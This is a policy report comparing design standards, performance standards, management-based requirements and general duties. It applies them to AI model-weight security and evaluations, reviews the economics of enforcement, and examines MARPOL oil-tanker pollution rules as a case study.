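# Design standards or performance standards for verifiable AI safety requirements

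## What is the difference between a design standard and a performance standard?

A design standard is a legal rule that prescribes equipment, an architecture or a practice, while a performance standard sets a measurable result and leaves the method to the firm. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) uses car exhaust as an example. A law can require every new car to have a particular type of catalytic converter (a device that makes exhaust less toxic), or it can require every new car to meet an emission standard and let manufacturers work out how.

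The choice between a design standard and a performance standard changes what verification involves. Verification here means that an outsider checks whether a firm meets a requirement, with acceptable cost and error. Anyone who looks under a car can confirm that it has a catalytic converter, as a design standard might require. Checking its emissions against a performance standard takes instruments, a test procedure and some assurance that the car is as clean on the road as it was in the test. Montgomery and colleagues, following Hemenway (1980), divide a performance standard into three parts: a requirement in words (the exhaust must be clean), a criterion in numbers (how much of a pollutant it may contain) and a test to measure that amount, without which the criterion is of little use to an inspector.

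Lawmakers now face this choice for artificial intelligence, mostly with frontier developers in mind, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find security holes in software or whether it deceives its users. Several also publish a safety framework, a document on how the company assesses and handles severe risks. An evaluation could serve as the test in a performance standard. But a law that requires a developer to write and follow a safety framework prescribes no particular safeguard and sets no measurable result, so it doesn't fit either definition well.

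The simple distinction between design and performance standards is hard to apply in older fields too. Montgomery and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum. They quote a US court that saw little difference between requiring that a driver can see in the dark and requiring that the car has lights, and reply that the difference will matter if infrared equipment becomes cheaper than lamps. They illustrate the far performance end with a joke that one of them often heard at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." But "Be safe" has no criterion and no test, so it differs in kind from an emission limit.

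### Four types of rule

A committee of the US National Academies, a body that advises the government on science, proposed a better scheme in a 2018 report on high-hazard industries such as pipelines and offshore drilling. The report's chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts rules in two ways. The first is whether a rule requires a means (take this action) or an end (reach or avoid this outcome). The second is whether it targets one contributor to the problem, which the committee calls micro, or the whole problem, which it calls macro.

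The US road safety regulator has hundreds of micro standards for vehicles, covering lighting, braking, stability and so on, and each deals with one factor in crashes, almost in isolation. Its fuel economy rule is a macro standard because it requires each manufacturer's fleet to reach a specified average, regardless of the weight of the car or the size of the engine.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
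| **Micro: one part of the problem** | Design standard. Example: install a particular type of valve | Performance standard. Example: keep sulfur dioxide emissions below a certain level |
| **Macro: the whole problem** | Management-based requirement. Example: set up and carry out a safety management programme | General duty. Example: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

The examples are the committee's. In the lower row, a management-based requirement means that a firm must analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it, but the firm picks the valves and the alarms. A general duty forbids the final harm without setting a measure or a method. It mostly takes effect through the penalty or lawsuit that follows an accident, though the prospect of paying can change behaviour beforehand. For example, the National Academies mention the signs that cleaners put on wet floors to stop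 people from slipping.

The grid's categories are not exact. The fuel economy rule is a macro rule that commands an end, but it sets a precise number, so that cell is not limited to vague duties. Whether a rule is micro or macro also depends on what the regulator sees as the whole problem. A limit on sulfur dioxide is micro if the goal is to protect health, because sulfur dioxide is only one contributor to bad health, but it would be macro for a regulator whose only task was to cut sulfur dioxide.

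In ordinary usage, the label "performance-based" applies to more than one cell of this grid. Traditionally, it means a rule that specifies an outcome and leaves the means open. The National Academies' list of common names uses it for two cells, the one with emission limits and the one with management-based requirements. Management-based requirements also leave the choice of technology open, and people who contrast them with "prescriptive" rules use the more flattering label. The aviation joke uses it for a third cell, the general duty.

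Cary Coglianese, who sat on the committee, and Thomas Menzies, who directed its staff, object to this in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*. They say management rules are "mislabeled" when they are called performance standards, because a firm can comply without showing any reduction in the risk of a major accident. The rules are also prescriptive, since a firm must produce a written risk analysis even if it believes it has a better alternative.

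### One AI obligation in four forms

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files and has enough hardware can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose a legislature's only goal is to prevent the theft of weights. (For a regulator worried about what criminals do with a stolen model, theft would be only one route to the harm.) The rules below and their numbers are hypothetical.

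An example of a design standard is "No one may copy the weights off the machines that store them without the approval of two authorised employees." The inspector examines the access settings, the list of people who can approve a copy and the log of past copies, and then tries to make a copy with a single approval. Two competent inspectors should reach the same answer, but they learn only whether this safeguard is in place. A thief could still bribe two employees, or get in through a flaw in the server software that the rule does not cover.

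A performance standard might require that outside testers, given thirty days and an ordinary employee's login, fail to obtain a copy of the model's weights. The developer may then protect the weights however it likes. The inspector reads the testers' report and asks who the testers were, who paid them, which attacks the developer had forbidden, and whether they attacked the systems that hold the weights all year or a tidier version set up for the test. A pass is evidence of what those testers could do in thirty days, but much weaker evidence of what a foreign intelligence service could do in two years.

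A management-based requirement might read, "Analyse how someone could steal the weights, write a security programme, carry it out and revise it every year." The inspector reads the analysis and the programme, then looks for evidence that the developer is carrying the programme out, such as training records, internal audits and employees who can describe their duties. To judge the quality of the analysis, the inspector needs nearly as much security expertise as the developer. The National Academies list this as a known weakness of management-based requirements, since an agency may lack people who can review a plan written for one particular firm.

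Under a general duty, the rule would be "Do not let anyone steal the weights." An inspector has nothing to check before a theft. Afterwards, an investigator can look for traces of the intrusion and for a copy in the wrong hands, but either may be missing, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The National Academies also question relying on penalties after the event, because firms may not believe that an accident will happen to them, bankruptcy and insurance limit what they would pay, and a penalty may be unacceptable as the only control where the harm could be catastrophic.

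A single rule can combine design and performance standards. The National Academies give the example of requiring protective equipment (a means) that has passed tests for fire and impact resistance (an end). A rule for protecting AI model weights could likewise require access controls that have withstood a specified attack.

### Ways in which performance standards differ

Calling a rule a performance standard describes it less fully than it seems to. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, names six dimensions on which such standards vary and argues that policymakers therefore cannot expect them all to work alike. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, gives the two extremes of each dimension. The right-hand column below applies them to the break-in test.

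| Dimension | Poles | Two versions of the break-in test |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Loose or tight | "Withstand a serious attack", or thirty days against a stated kind of tester |
| Distance from the law's goal | Close or distant | No copy gets out, or staff notice an intruder within an hour |
| How performance is determined | Measured or predicted | Testers attack the live system, or engineers calculate the odds of a theft |
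| Basis of the standard | Ideal or feasible | No attacker ever succeeds, or security matches the best now achievable |
| Unit of analysis | Individual or aggregate | Every data centre passes, or the developer's sites pass on average |
| Burden of proof | Regulator or regulated firm | The regulator must show a weakness, or the developer must show that it passed |

Regulators have to rely on prediction when they cannot wait for the real event. If a building code requires that people be able to leave a building within a set time, compliance has to be judged by a drill or a calculation, because the fire has not happened yet. This matters for AI because most of the severe harms that worry regulators have not happened yet either. The quality of the rule then depends on the quality of the prediction.

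When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof can matter more than the threshold in the rule. Suppose the testers run out of time with a promising attack half finished. Under the same threshold, the developer carries on as before if the regulator has to prove a weakness, but must stop or pay for another test if the developer has to prove security.

A performance standard can be so specific that it removes the freedom it is supposed to provide. Coglianese notes that if only one method can currently achieve the required result, the rule offers no more flexibility than an order to use that method. Montgomery and colleagues make a similar point about a rule that fixes the performance of a single pump in an industrial process. A strict enough break-in test could therefore be a design standard in practice, for as long as only one security architecture can pass it.

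### Triggers, limits and what a passed test proves

A number in a law is often only a trigger, a threshold that decides when an obligation starts, and does not itself set a performance standard. For example, a rule might require any developer that trains a model with more than a stated amount of computing to adopt the two-person control described above. A developer may cross that threshold but must then adopt the control, which is a design standard. A limit, by contrast, is a threshold that a firm may not cross, such as a maximum rate at which a model may comply with dangerous requests.

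A regulator could use the same evaluation as a trigger or as a limit. For example, a test of whether a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon could trigger stricter security, or it could bar release above a certain score. Errors have different consequences in the two cases. If a trigger goes off needlessly, the developer takes precautions it did not need. If it fails to go off, none of the duties attached to it apply, however well the legislature drafted them. An error in a limit leads the regulator to clear a dangerous model or block a harmless one.

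Compliance with a rule is also different from effectiveness, which is reducing the harm the rule was written for. Coglianese gives an example in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017). US regulators required medicines and hazardous household products to come in containers that met a performance standard for child resistance. Manufacturers complied, but many adults found the containers so hard to open that they left them open afterwards, which increased the risk of child poisoning. Years passed before regulators developed a standard that also covered adult access.

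Poisonings can at least be counted, but Coglianese and Menzies note that it is difficult to assess how well rules prevent catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare. Ten years without a known model theft might mean that a security rule worked, that nobody tried very hard to steal a model, or that nobody noticed a theft. Verification in the sense used here therefore almost always means verifying compliance. An inspector can confirm that a developer passed the break-in test, but the claim that passing it makes theft less likely needs separate evidence.

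### The official preference for performance standards

Governments have long officially favored performance standards. Under the eighth principle of *Executive Order #12866*, which President Clinton signed in 1993 to govern how US federal agencies write regulations, each agency "shall, to the extent feasible, specify performance objectives" rather than the "behavior or manner of compliance".

People who cite the order often omit its qualifiers. One is "to the extent feasible", and an opening clause also limits all twelve principles to what the law permits and to cases where they apply. Under the fifth principle, agencies must also consider predictability and enforcement costs alongside flexibility and innovation, and these sometimes favour a design standard. Read literally, the order also disfavours the management-based requirements in the grid, whatever their supporters call them, because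 they specify behaviour.

Later administrations kept the provision. President Obama's Executive Order 13563, in the Federal Register (2011), reaffirmed the principles of the 1993 order. President Trump's Executive Order 14215, in the Federal Register (2025), left those principles unchanged but extended them to independent regulatory agencies by rewriting the 1993 order's definition of "agency", which had exempted them. The new definition still excludes the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

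Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) confirm in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that the administration has left the 1993 order in effect, but they argue that newer orders have substantially changed how it works. One of these requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one. Agencies still submit rules under the 1993 order. For example, the Office of Management and Budget's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* lists a proposed rule that arrived on 20 August 2026.

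The international counterpart is Article 2.8 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which binds members of the World Trade Organization. UNCTAD's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a training course from the United Nations trade body, dates the agreement's entry into force to 1995. "Wherever appropriate", members must base technical regulations on product requirements "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics", because a rule written around one country's customary design can shut out a foreign product that works just as well. The article covers only technical regulations, which, according to teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2025), set out characteristics of a product, such as its size, functions or labelling, and cover production methods in certain cases where those affect the product. A rule about what an AI product must do when a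 customer uses it might therefore qualify, but a rule about who may enter a developer's server room probably would not.

Neither text offers evidence that performance standards work better. When Coglianese reviewed the evidence in 2017, he found little and called their supposed superiority "largely theoretical, even conjectural". Montgomery and colleagues, who favour performance standards, report that US agencies often choose design standards despite the presidential instructions. One explanation they consider is that design standards are easier to analyse, monitor and enforce.

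## When does economic theory favour prescribing the method over the result?

The economic case for performance standards starts from the fact that firms know their own costs better than a regulator does. Suppose two factories must each cut their emissions by 100 tonnes a year. The first can do it by switching fuel for $400,000, or by installing a scrubber, a device that washes pollutants out of exhaust gas, for $900,000. The second needs a scrubber, which would cost it $700,000. Requiring both to install scrubbers would cost them $1.6 million in total, while requiring each to cut 100 tonnes would achieve the same reduction for $1.1 million, and the regulator could set that requirement without knowing any of these costs.

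This argument has persuaded economists to regard design standards as inefficient in virtually every setting, according to *Performance, Process, and Design Standards in Environmental Regulation* (Hueth and Melkonyan, 2003). But it assumes that firms can find the cheap method. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) reports from a workshop of regulators and researchers that some firms, especially small ones, would rather be told what to do than pay to search for a method. The argument also assumes that firms will reach the required result, and most of the theory below concerns cases where they might not.

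### When a firm obeys

A firm that cares only about money, and is indifferent to risk, compares what it gains by violating a rule with what it expects to pay for it. It obeys when

p × F ≥ G

where p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty and G is the gain from violating. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. FindLaw gives the usual formula for the right fine, which is the harm divided by the probability of detection. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities detect it a quarter of the time, the fine should be $4,000.

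Suppose a regulator wants to remove some harm and can choose between two rules. The first is a performance standard that requires a firm to eliminate the harm by any method. Violating it saves the firm $1 million, the penalty is $10 million and the regulator detects 5% of violations. The expected penalty is $500,000, so the firm violates the rule and removes none of the harm. The second rule is a design standard that requires a device costing $1.5 million. The device removes only 70% of the harm, but an inspector will notice its absence 90% of the time. The expected penalty for not having it is $9 million, so the firm installs it.

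The design standard costs 50% more than the performance standard and leaves 30% of the harm in place, but it does better here because the firm obeys it. This advantage disappears once the probability of detection under the performance standard reaches 10%. The expected penalty then equals the firm's $1 million gain from violating the standard, so the firm complies and removes all of the harm for $1 million. In general, the firm switches to compliance when the probability of detection, p, reaches G/F, where G is the gain from violation and F is the penalty. The quality of the device doesn't affect this threshold.

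The firm may install the device even if it isn't worth its price. The device costs $1.5 million and removes 70% of the harm, so it is worthwhile only if the total harm exceeds about $2.1 million. Suppose the harm is $1.8 million and detection stays at 5%. Society would gain from the performance standard if firms obeyed it, but having no rule would be better than having the design standard.

A larger fine can make up for weak detection, but only up to the value of the firm's assets. At 5% detection, a fine of $20 million would be enough if the firm could pay it. The table below shows how often the regulator must detect violations of each rule when the firm's assets limit the fine.

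| Most the firm can pay | Detection needed for the performance standard | Detection needed for the design standard |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | 15% |
| $4 million | 25% | 37.5% |
| $2 million | 50% | 75% |
| $1 million | 100% | Impossible |

The design standard always needs a higher detection rate, because the device costs more than meeting the performance standard. It keeps working at lower asset levels than the performance standard does only because an inspector can achieve 90% detection, and it too fails once the firm has less than about $1.7 million to lose. Hueth and Melkonyan build their model around this problem, assuming that the social damage from pollution exceeds the firm's entire wealth, so even certain detection cannot make the firm bear the full cost of its choices. Punishing individuals as well as companies is one way around this limit. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992)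 conclude that fines or prison for individuals may improve efficiency in some circumstances, though corporate penalties are still justified in many cases.

Regulators also tend to have a poor idea of p. Agencies often list a firm as compliant only because nobody has established a violation. Heyes (1998) cites a 1979 audit of the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which only 3% of the sources the agency had designated as compliant with air emission standards actually were.

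### Measurement error

So far we have assumed that inspectors may miss violations but never accuse an innocent firm. Noisy measurements cause both errors. Suppose the legal limit is 100 units of pollution and test readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10. A firm that emits 90 units will fail about 16% of tests. The regulator can reduce this to about 2% by acting only on readings above 110, but then a firm that emits 110 units will pass half the time.

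Wrongful penalties also weaken deterrence, because a firm that may pay the fine anyway has less reason to obey. If p₁ is the chance that a violator pays and p₀ the chance that an obedient firm pays, the condition becomes

(p₁ − p₀) × F ≥ G

In the earlier example, a 10% chance of detection was just enough to deter violations. If the regulator also fines 3% of compliant firms by mistake, complying reduces a firm's chance of being fined by only 7 percentage points. That saves the firm $700,000 in expected penalties, which is too little to stop it from violating. A higher fine would restore the incentive, but compliant firms fined by mistake would also pay more.

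Repeated tests can shrink this kind of error, and a regulator with a cheap instrument can take thousands of readings. Rare accidents provide few observations to average. Suppose a rule allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year. A plant that meets it has a 99% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and a plant ten times as dangerous has a 90% chance. A clean record therefore does little to distinguish the two plants, and the regulator must rely on predictions. Coglianese and Menzies made the same complaint about judging whether rules prevent catastrophes.

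Inspectors can also misjudge equipment, for instance by accepting a fake or broken device. The theory favours prescribing the method only if errors in checking the method are smaller than errors in measuring the result.

### A reason that has nothing to do with enforcement

David Besanko, in *Performance versus Design Standards in the Regulation of Pollution* (1987), found that a design standard can be better even when the regulator can enforce either rule perfectly. He modelled an oligopoly, a market with so few firms that each one's output affects the price. Oligopolists already produce less than would be best for society, and a limit on total emissions makes them produce even less, because firms usually comply partly by cleaning up and partly by cutting output. If they are instead ordered to install a fixed amount of control equipment, producing more does not add to their clean-up costs,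 so they produce more than they would under an emission limit.

A simplified example shows the mechanism. A single firm can sell *q* units at a price of 10 − *q* and produces them at no cost. Each unit causes one unit of pollution, and removing *a* units of pollution costs *a*²/2. The regulator wants no more than 2 units of pollution to remain.

Under an emission limit, the firm must remove q − 2 units, so it maximises q(10 − q) − (q − 2)²/2 and produces 4. Under a design standard, the equipment is a fixed cost, so the firm ignores it when choosing output, maximises q(10 − q) and produces 5. The regulator must then require equipment that removes 3 units. The last column of the table shows the output's value to buyers (10q − q²/2) minus the clean-up cost. The lower two rows repeat the calculation for a competitive market, where firms expand until the price equals the cost of one more unit.

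| Market and rule | Output | Pollution removed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, emission limit | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| Monopoly, design standard | 5 | 3 | 33 |
| Competition, emission limit | 6 | 4 | 34 |
| Competition, design standard | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The same amount of pollution remains in all four cases. The design standard does better under monopoly because the extra output is worth more than the extra equipment costs. It does much worse under competition because output was not too low to begin with and firms have no reason to limit polluting production.

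Besanko's argument therefore fails in competitive markets. It also depends on how the regulator writes the performance standard, because a limit can apply to total pollution or to pollution per unit of fuel or output. *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control* compares five forms of pollution standard and finds that they affect inputs, output and profits differently. Besanko assumes perfect enforcement, so his result doesn't help a regulator whose main difficulty is checking compliance.

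### How strict should a weakly enforced rule be?

A regulator that cannot enforce a demanding performance standard can also set a weaker one, as W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *Optimal Standards with Incomplete Enforcement* (1979). According to *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (Jones, 1989), a firm that violates a quality standard in their model pays the same lump sum however large the violation. In that model, an agency that lacks the resources to secure full compliance should, in most circumstances, choose a less stringent standard than it would if every firm complied.

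A stricter rule makes some firms stop complying. Suppose one factory can remove pollution for $2,000 a tonne and another for $2,500, and the expected penalty for any violation is $100,000. If each must remove 40 tonnes, compliance costs them $80,000 and $100,000. Neither cost exceeds the penalty, so both comply and together they remove 80 tonnes. If the regulator raises the requirement to 50 tonnes, the first factory still complies, at a cost of $100,000, but the second would have to spend $125,000, so it accepts the penalty and removes nothing. The total falls to 50 tonnes.

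Jones shows that the advice depends on how the penalty is structured, and the paper's review of US practice finds that penalty policies vary with the violation. If the two factories instead expect to pay $3,000 for each tonne they fall short, both would rather remove the tonne than pay, so the stricter rule now yields 100 tonnes. Harford (1987) shows more generally that when fines rise in proportion to excess pollution, a firm cleans up until removing one more unit costs as much as the fine on that unit. Raising the standard then gives the firm no reason to stop cleaning up altogether.

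Another simplification is that the regulator's behaviour stays fixed. Garvie and Keeler (1994) point out that in Viscusi and Zeckhauser's model, as in much of the later work, penalties depend on how much the firm cleans up but not on what the regulator does. Arguedas (2008) lets the regulator choose the standard and the probability of inspection together to minimise the combined cost of pollution, clean-up and enforcement. Stricter laws tend to need costlier enforcement, and Immordino and Pagano conclude in *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption* that a well-meaning government should set lower standards where incomes are low or officials are corrupt. In their international data, environmental standards do rise with income and fall with corruption.

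Viscusi and Zeckhauser's argument applies to any rule that firms can ignore, including an order to buy an expensive device, so it does not favour design standards as such. It also implies that loosening the performance standard in the first example could make it work. With a 5% chance of detection, that firm would obey any limit that cost it up to $500,000 to meet. If the first $500,000 of spending removes 70% of the harm, a looser performance standard achieves as much as the device at a third of the price. If it removes only 10%, the device is still the better choice.

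### Rules that are cheap to enforce

In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) examine why governments so often limit or ban an activity when economists would tax it. One of their examples is the American "blue laws" against selling liquor on Sundays. With a Sunday tax, people who badly wanted a drink could still buy one, but shops could record Sunday sales as Saturday sales, and an inspector would have to go through the books. With a ban, the inspector only needs to drive past the shop to see whether it is open. A neighbour or rival shopkeeper could also notice a violation of the ban, but couldn't tell whether the shop had paid a tax.

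In their model, an enforcer gets a private reward A for each conviction. Proving any violation in court costs the enforcer c. Detecting a breach of a ban costs nothing, but detecting an unpaid tax costs an additional K. Enforcers will therefore pursue breaches of the ban if A is greater than c, and unpaid taxes only if A is greater than K + c.

For example, suppose each firm's activity does 7 units of harm, and half the firms gain 10 from it while the other half gain 2. Ideally only the high-gain firms would operate. A tax of 7 achieves this, with an average net benefit of 1.5 per firm in the industry. A ban closes every firm, so the net benefit is zero. With no enforcement, every firm operates and society loses an average of 1 per firm. If c is 1 and K is 4, the tax is best when the enforcer's reward is above 5, the ban is best when it is between 1 and 5, and neither works below 1. The tax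 achieves the ideal outcome even though some firms cheat, as long as there is enough investigation to keep the low-gain firms from operating.

The ban is better than an unenforced tax only because Glaeser and Shleifer assume that the unregulated industry does more harm than good. If 80% of firms gained 10, the average gain would be 8.4, more than the harm of 7, and a ban would be worse than leaving the industry alone. They also ignore the costs of investigation and proof when they calculate welfare. They concede that crude rules encourage workarounds. When Mexico restricted its banks from borrowing abroad, the banks still did so through elaborate swap contracts.

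Raising the enforcer's reward, through measures such as triple damages or payments to whistleblowers, could make the tax work. Glaeser and Shleifer think this has limits, since a large enough reward will also tempt enforcers to bring bad cases and lead to more false convictions.

The comparison between bans and taxes applies to design and performance standards only through the cost of discovering a violation. A limit on tonnes of an invisible gas is a quantity rule, but it is expensive to check. A design standard has the advantage of a ban if the prescribed safeguard is visible to people who would complain if it were missing. A required setting in a company's software is also a design standard, but it lacks this advantage because neighbours can't see it.

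### When the regulator sees the equipment but not the pollution

Fullerton (2001) notes that where emissions are difficult or impossible to measure, the authorities can at least enforce rules requiring proper installation of a scrubber or a catalytic converter. Montero (2005), in *Pollution Markets with Imperfectly Observed Emissions*, examines whether firms could keep some flexibility even then. In his model, a firm's emissions are its output times its emission rate, the pollution per unit of output. The regulator can observe the firm's control technology, and therefore its emission rate, but not its output. It can require the same rate of every firm, or it can issue tradable permits based on the rate, so that firms with high clean-up costs pay others to clean up more. The permits give firms the same freedom as performance standards to find the cheapest way to comply, though they are not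 performance standards in the strict sense.

A permit market may lead the wrong firms to clean up. Suppose one boiler runs 1,000 hours a year and another 8,000, and each emits one unit of pollution an hour. If both must halve their rate, 4,500 units remain. Under a permit market that requires the same average rate, one boiler might eliminate its pollution and sell permits to the other. This leaves 1,000 units if the busier boiler cleans up, but 8,000 if the other one does. The regulator can't tell which has happened because it can't see how many hours each boiler runs.

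Montero proves that uniform standards can beat permits only if at least one of two conditions holds. Either the firms that produce least are the ones that can clean up cheaply, as with the idle boiler, or cleaning up makes further production more expensive, so that clean firms shrink relative to dirty ones. Neither condition is sufficient, because permits never cost firms more in total than the uniform standard, and the savings can outweigh the extra pollution. In Montero's numerical examples, permits raise net benefits by 33% in a favourable case and lower them by 8% in an unfavourable one.

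Santiago, Chile, has run a market of this kind for about 600 boilers, ovens and similar sources. Inspectors check features such as size and fuel type to estimate the most each source could emit. Montero considers adding the city's diesel buses, which produced almost 40% of Santiago's particulate pollution, compared with about 5% from the sources already in the market. Buses that switched to natural gas would probably run less, and older, little-used buses were the most likely to switch, so both warning signs were present. He suggests combining permits with an emission standard specific to buses.

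The case for uniform standards disappears if the regulator can measure emissions accurately and sets the right number of permits. It also disappears if all firms are alike, since standards and permits then have the same effect. Montero assumes that checking the technology is free and that every firm complies, so his result is about what a regulator can observe, while Glaeser and Shleifer's is about the cost of checking.

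### Predictions for the cases

Hueth and Melkonyan combine several of these difficulties. In their model, the firm knows more than the regulator about which technology works best, but may have a private reason to prefer a worse one. The regulator can pay to measure pollution, pay to watch what the firm does, or order a technology it knows is better than a random pick. Penalties on results work best when measurement is cheap and the penalty needed won't bankrupt the firm. Ordering a technology works best when measurement is expensive and the firm knows little that the regulator doesn't. If the firm had no private reason to choose badly, ordering a technology would never be efficient in this model.

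They also distinguish choosing a technology from using it properly. A built-in measure, such as a separate ballast tank, works simply by being there, while an operated measure, such as an oil filter with a running cost, works only if someone runs it each time. A single inspection can establish whether a tank exists. With a filter, the operator can gain every day by switching it off, and the p in the inequality is the chance of catching an operator who has done so.

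The table extends these conditions to the report's four types of rule.

| Rule | Should do best when | Should fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Design standard | Outsiders can check the safeguard, and it removes much of the harm | The safeguard is easy to fake or switch off, or better methods appear |
| Performance standard | Measurement is cheap and accurate, firms differ, and they can pay the penalty | Harm is rare, hard to trace or larger than the firm's assets |
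| Management-based requirement | Risks differ from site to site and the regulator can judge a firm's plan | Firms can satisfy inspectors with paperwork |
| General duty | Investigators can trace the harm and the firm can pay for it | The harm is irreversible or would bankrupt the firm |

The row on management-based requirements follows the National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, which recommends considering them where risks arise from how a firm's own operations interact and the regulator may not know about those risks. The *Summary Assessment* also warns that there is a lack of systematic evidence on when each type of rule works, so the table's predictions still need to be tested.

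The theory predicts that oil tanker owners will obey rules about equipment that inspectors can see in port more reliably than limits on what a ship discharges far out at sea. Compliance should be best when the required measures are built into the ship. Performance standards should suit power stations much better, because power stations are large and stay in one place, and an instrument in the chimney can record emissions continuously. Performance standards should not suit farm runoff, which the USDA Economic Research Service describes as difficult or even impossible to observe.

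Building codes are a harder test of the theory because a fire or an earthquake may not come for decades, and the builder may have gone out of business by then. The theory therefore predicts that a code that sets results will work only if officials can trust the calculations builders submit before construction. It also predicts that small builders will mostly stick to published methods even when the law lets them design their own.

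The theory also predicts that performance standards will encourage invention only where someone measures the result well. Where measurement is poor, the most profitable invention may be one that improves the measured result without improving the actual one. More inspections should have little effect on a firm until p × F gets close to G, at which point they should have a large effect.

For AI, the prediction depends on how likely an outsider is to detect a dangerous model before it does harm, and on how much of the harm a prescribed safeguard would remove. A low chance of detection favours design standards only if the safeguard would remove a large share of the harm.

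## Why did tanker owners obey equipment rules but not discharge limits?

Since about 1980, a single treaty has applied both kinds of rule to the same oil tankers, which allows an unusually direct comparison. MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, limits how much oil a tanker may discharge at sea (a performance standard) and requires owners to fit certain equipment (a design standard). Almost all owners fitted the equipment, some of which cost millions of dollars a ship. But many captains kept discharging far more oil than the treaty allowed, although the limits were cheaper to meet.

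### How oil got into the sea

A tanker carries oil in one direction and usually comes back without cargo. An empty tanker floats so high that its propeller can leave the water, so the crew pumps in seawater as ballast. Before MARPOL, most crews put the ballast in some of the cargo tanks and washed others with seawater. Oil left on the tank walls mixed with this water, and the crews pumped the mixture overboard before reaching the next loading port.

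*International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) reports that only about 0.4% of a tanker's cargo clings to its tanks, but for an average tanker that is 400 tons per voyage. (Mitchell's 1994 article gives 300.) Across the world's fleet, this came to a million tons or more a year, about twice as much as accidents released. Holidaymakers found oil on beaches, and seabirds died, though scientists disagreed about how much wider harm the oil did.

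A crew could keep most of this oil on board without new equipment, using a procedure called load on top. The crew collects the oily water in one tank, lets the oil rise, drains the water underneath and loads the next cargo on top of what remains. Shell developed and promoted the procedure in the 1960s, when oil companies feared that governments would otherwise require expensive equipment.

### Three limits and who could enforce them

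Governments agreed on three discharge limits in 1969. The limits took effect in 1978 and became part of MARPOL. A tanker had to meet every limit that applied to it.

| Limit | Who could detect a breach | Who could prosecute |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50 miles of a coast and in specially protected areas, no visible trace of oil | Patrol aircraft and ships | The state that detected it |
| Elsewhere, at most 60 litres of oil per mile | Patrol aircraft and ships | The flag state, where the ship is registered |
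| In total, at most 1/15,000 of cargo capacity per ballast voyage | Inspectors at the port where the tanker loads | The state that detected it or the flag state |

The total limit was the strictest. It allowed a tanker to discharge 1/15,000 of its capacity, so a 100,000-ton tanker could discharge about 6.7 tons instead of the usual 400, a cut of 98%. At a steady 60 litres a mile, it would reach this limit in roughly 130 miles.

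Patrols could not enforce the first two limits well. They had to watch a lot of ocean, and when they found a slick they often couldn't tell which ship had left it. They also had trouble establishing how many litres per mile a ship had discharged. The ban on visible traces was meant to solve this problem by making any sighting of a slick count as evidence of a breach, but tankers often avoided conviction even when the authorities had aerial photographs.

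The total limit allowed a much better test. A crew that obeys it arrives at the loading port with oily residue on board, so an inspector who finds completely clean tanks can assume that the crew dumped the oil. The test needs no instruments or patrols. But loading ports are in oil-exporting states, most of which had little interest in preventing marine pollution, and a port that inspected ships risked losing business to a neighbour that didn't. An industry official told Mitchell that there was no record of any prosecution under this rule.

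This complicates the economic theory, in which performance standards fail because results are expensive to measure. Here a rough check would have cost little, but the people in a position to make it had no reason to.

### The equipment and its price

MARPOL's equipment rules covered two technologies, segregated ballast tanks and crude oil washing. Segregated ballast tanks hold only ballast water and have their own pipes, so the water never touches the cargo. In crude oil washing, machines spray the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater while the ship unloads. This loosens the oil clinging to the tanks, which then goes ashore with the rest of the cargo.

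Segregated ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, and took up space that could have held cargo. Meeting the discharge limits through careful operation could save $17,000 a voyage in oil. An owner looking only at these figures would have preferred the discharge limits, which were $18,500 a voyage cheaper even before counting the $5 million. In 1978 one analyst predicted that compliance with the segregated ballast rule would be "negligible" because of the cost.

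The equipment rules also had less political support than the discharge limits. Governments had adopted the discharge limits unanimously, but in 1973 seven states voted against requiring segregated ballast on large new tankers. They included France and Japan, which had shipbuilding industries to protect, and Greece and Norway, home to many independent tanker owners.

But the $17,000 went to whoever owned the oil. Oil companies usually owned the cargoes they carried, so they gained by saving oil. Independent owners, who operated about two-thirds of the fleet, carried other people's oil for a fee based on the amount loaded, not the amount delivered. Dumping the residue cost them nothing, and load on top was extra work that benefited someone else. The oil companies strongly supported the 1/15,000 limit because they wanted independent carriers to stop dumping their oil.

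### What owners and captains did

The political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared the two sets of rules in *Regime Design Matters* (1994). Both applied to the same states and tankers over the same years, so differences in power or interests are unlikely to explain a difference in compliance. To assess compliance with the equipment rules, he used a commercial register of the large tankers in service at the end of 1991.

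| Year built | Required equipment | Share of tankers that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 or earlier | Segregated tanks or crude oil washing | 94% |
| 1980 to 1982 | Segregated tanks | 98% |
| After 1982 | Both | 98% |

Tankers of all nations complied, including those from countries that had opposed the rules. The register leaves out ships scrapped before 1991, so it cannot show how many older tankers were scrapped instead of refitted.

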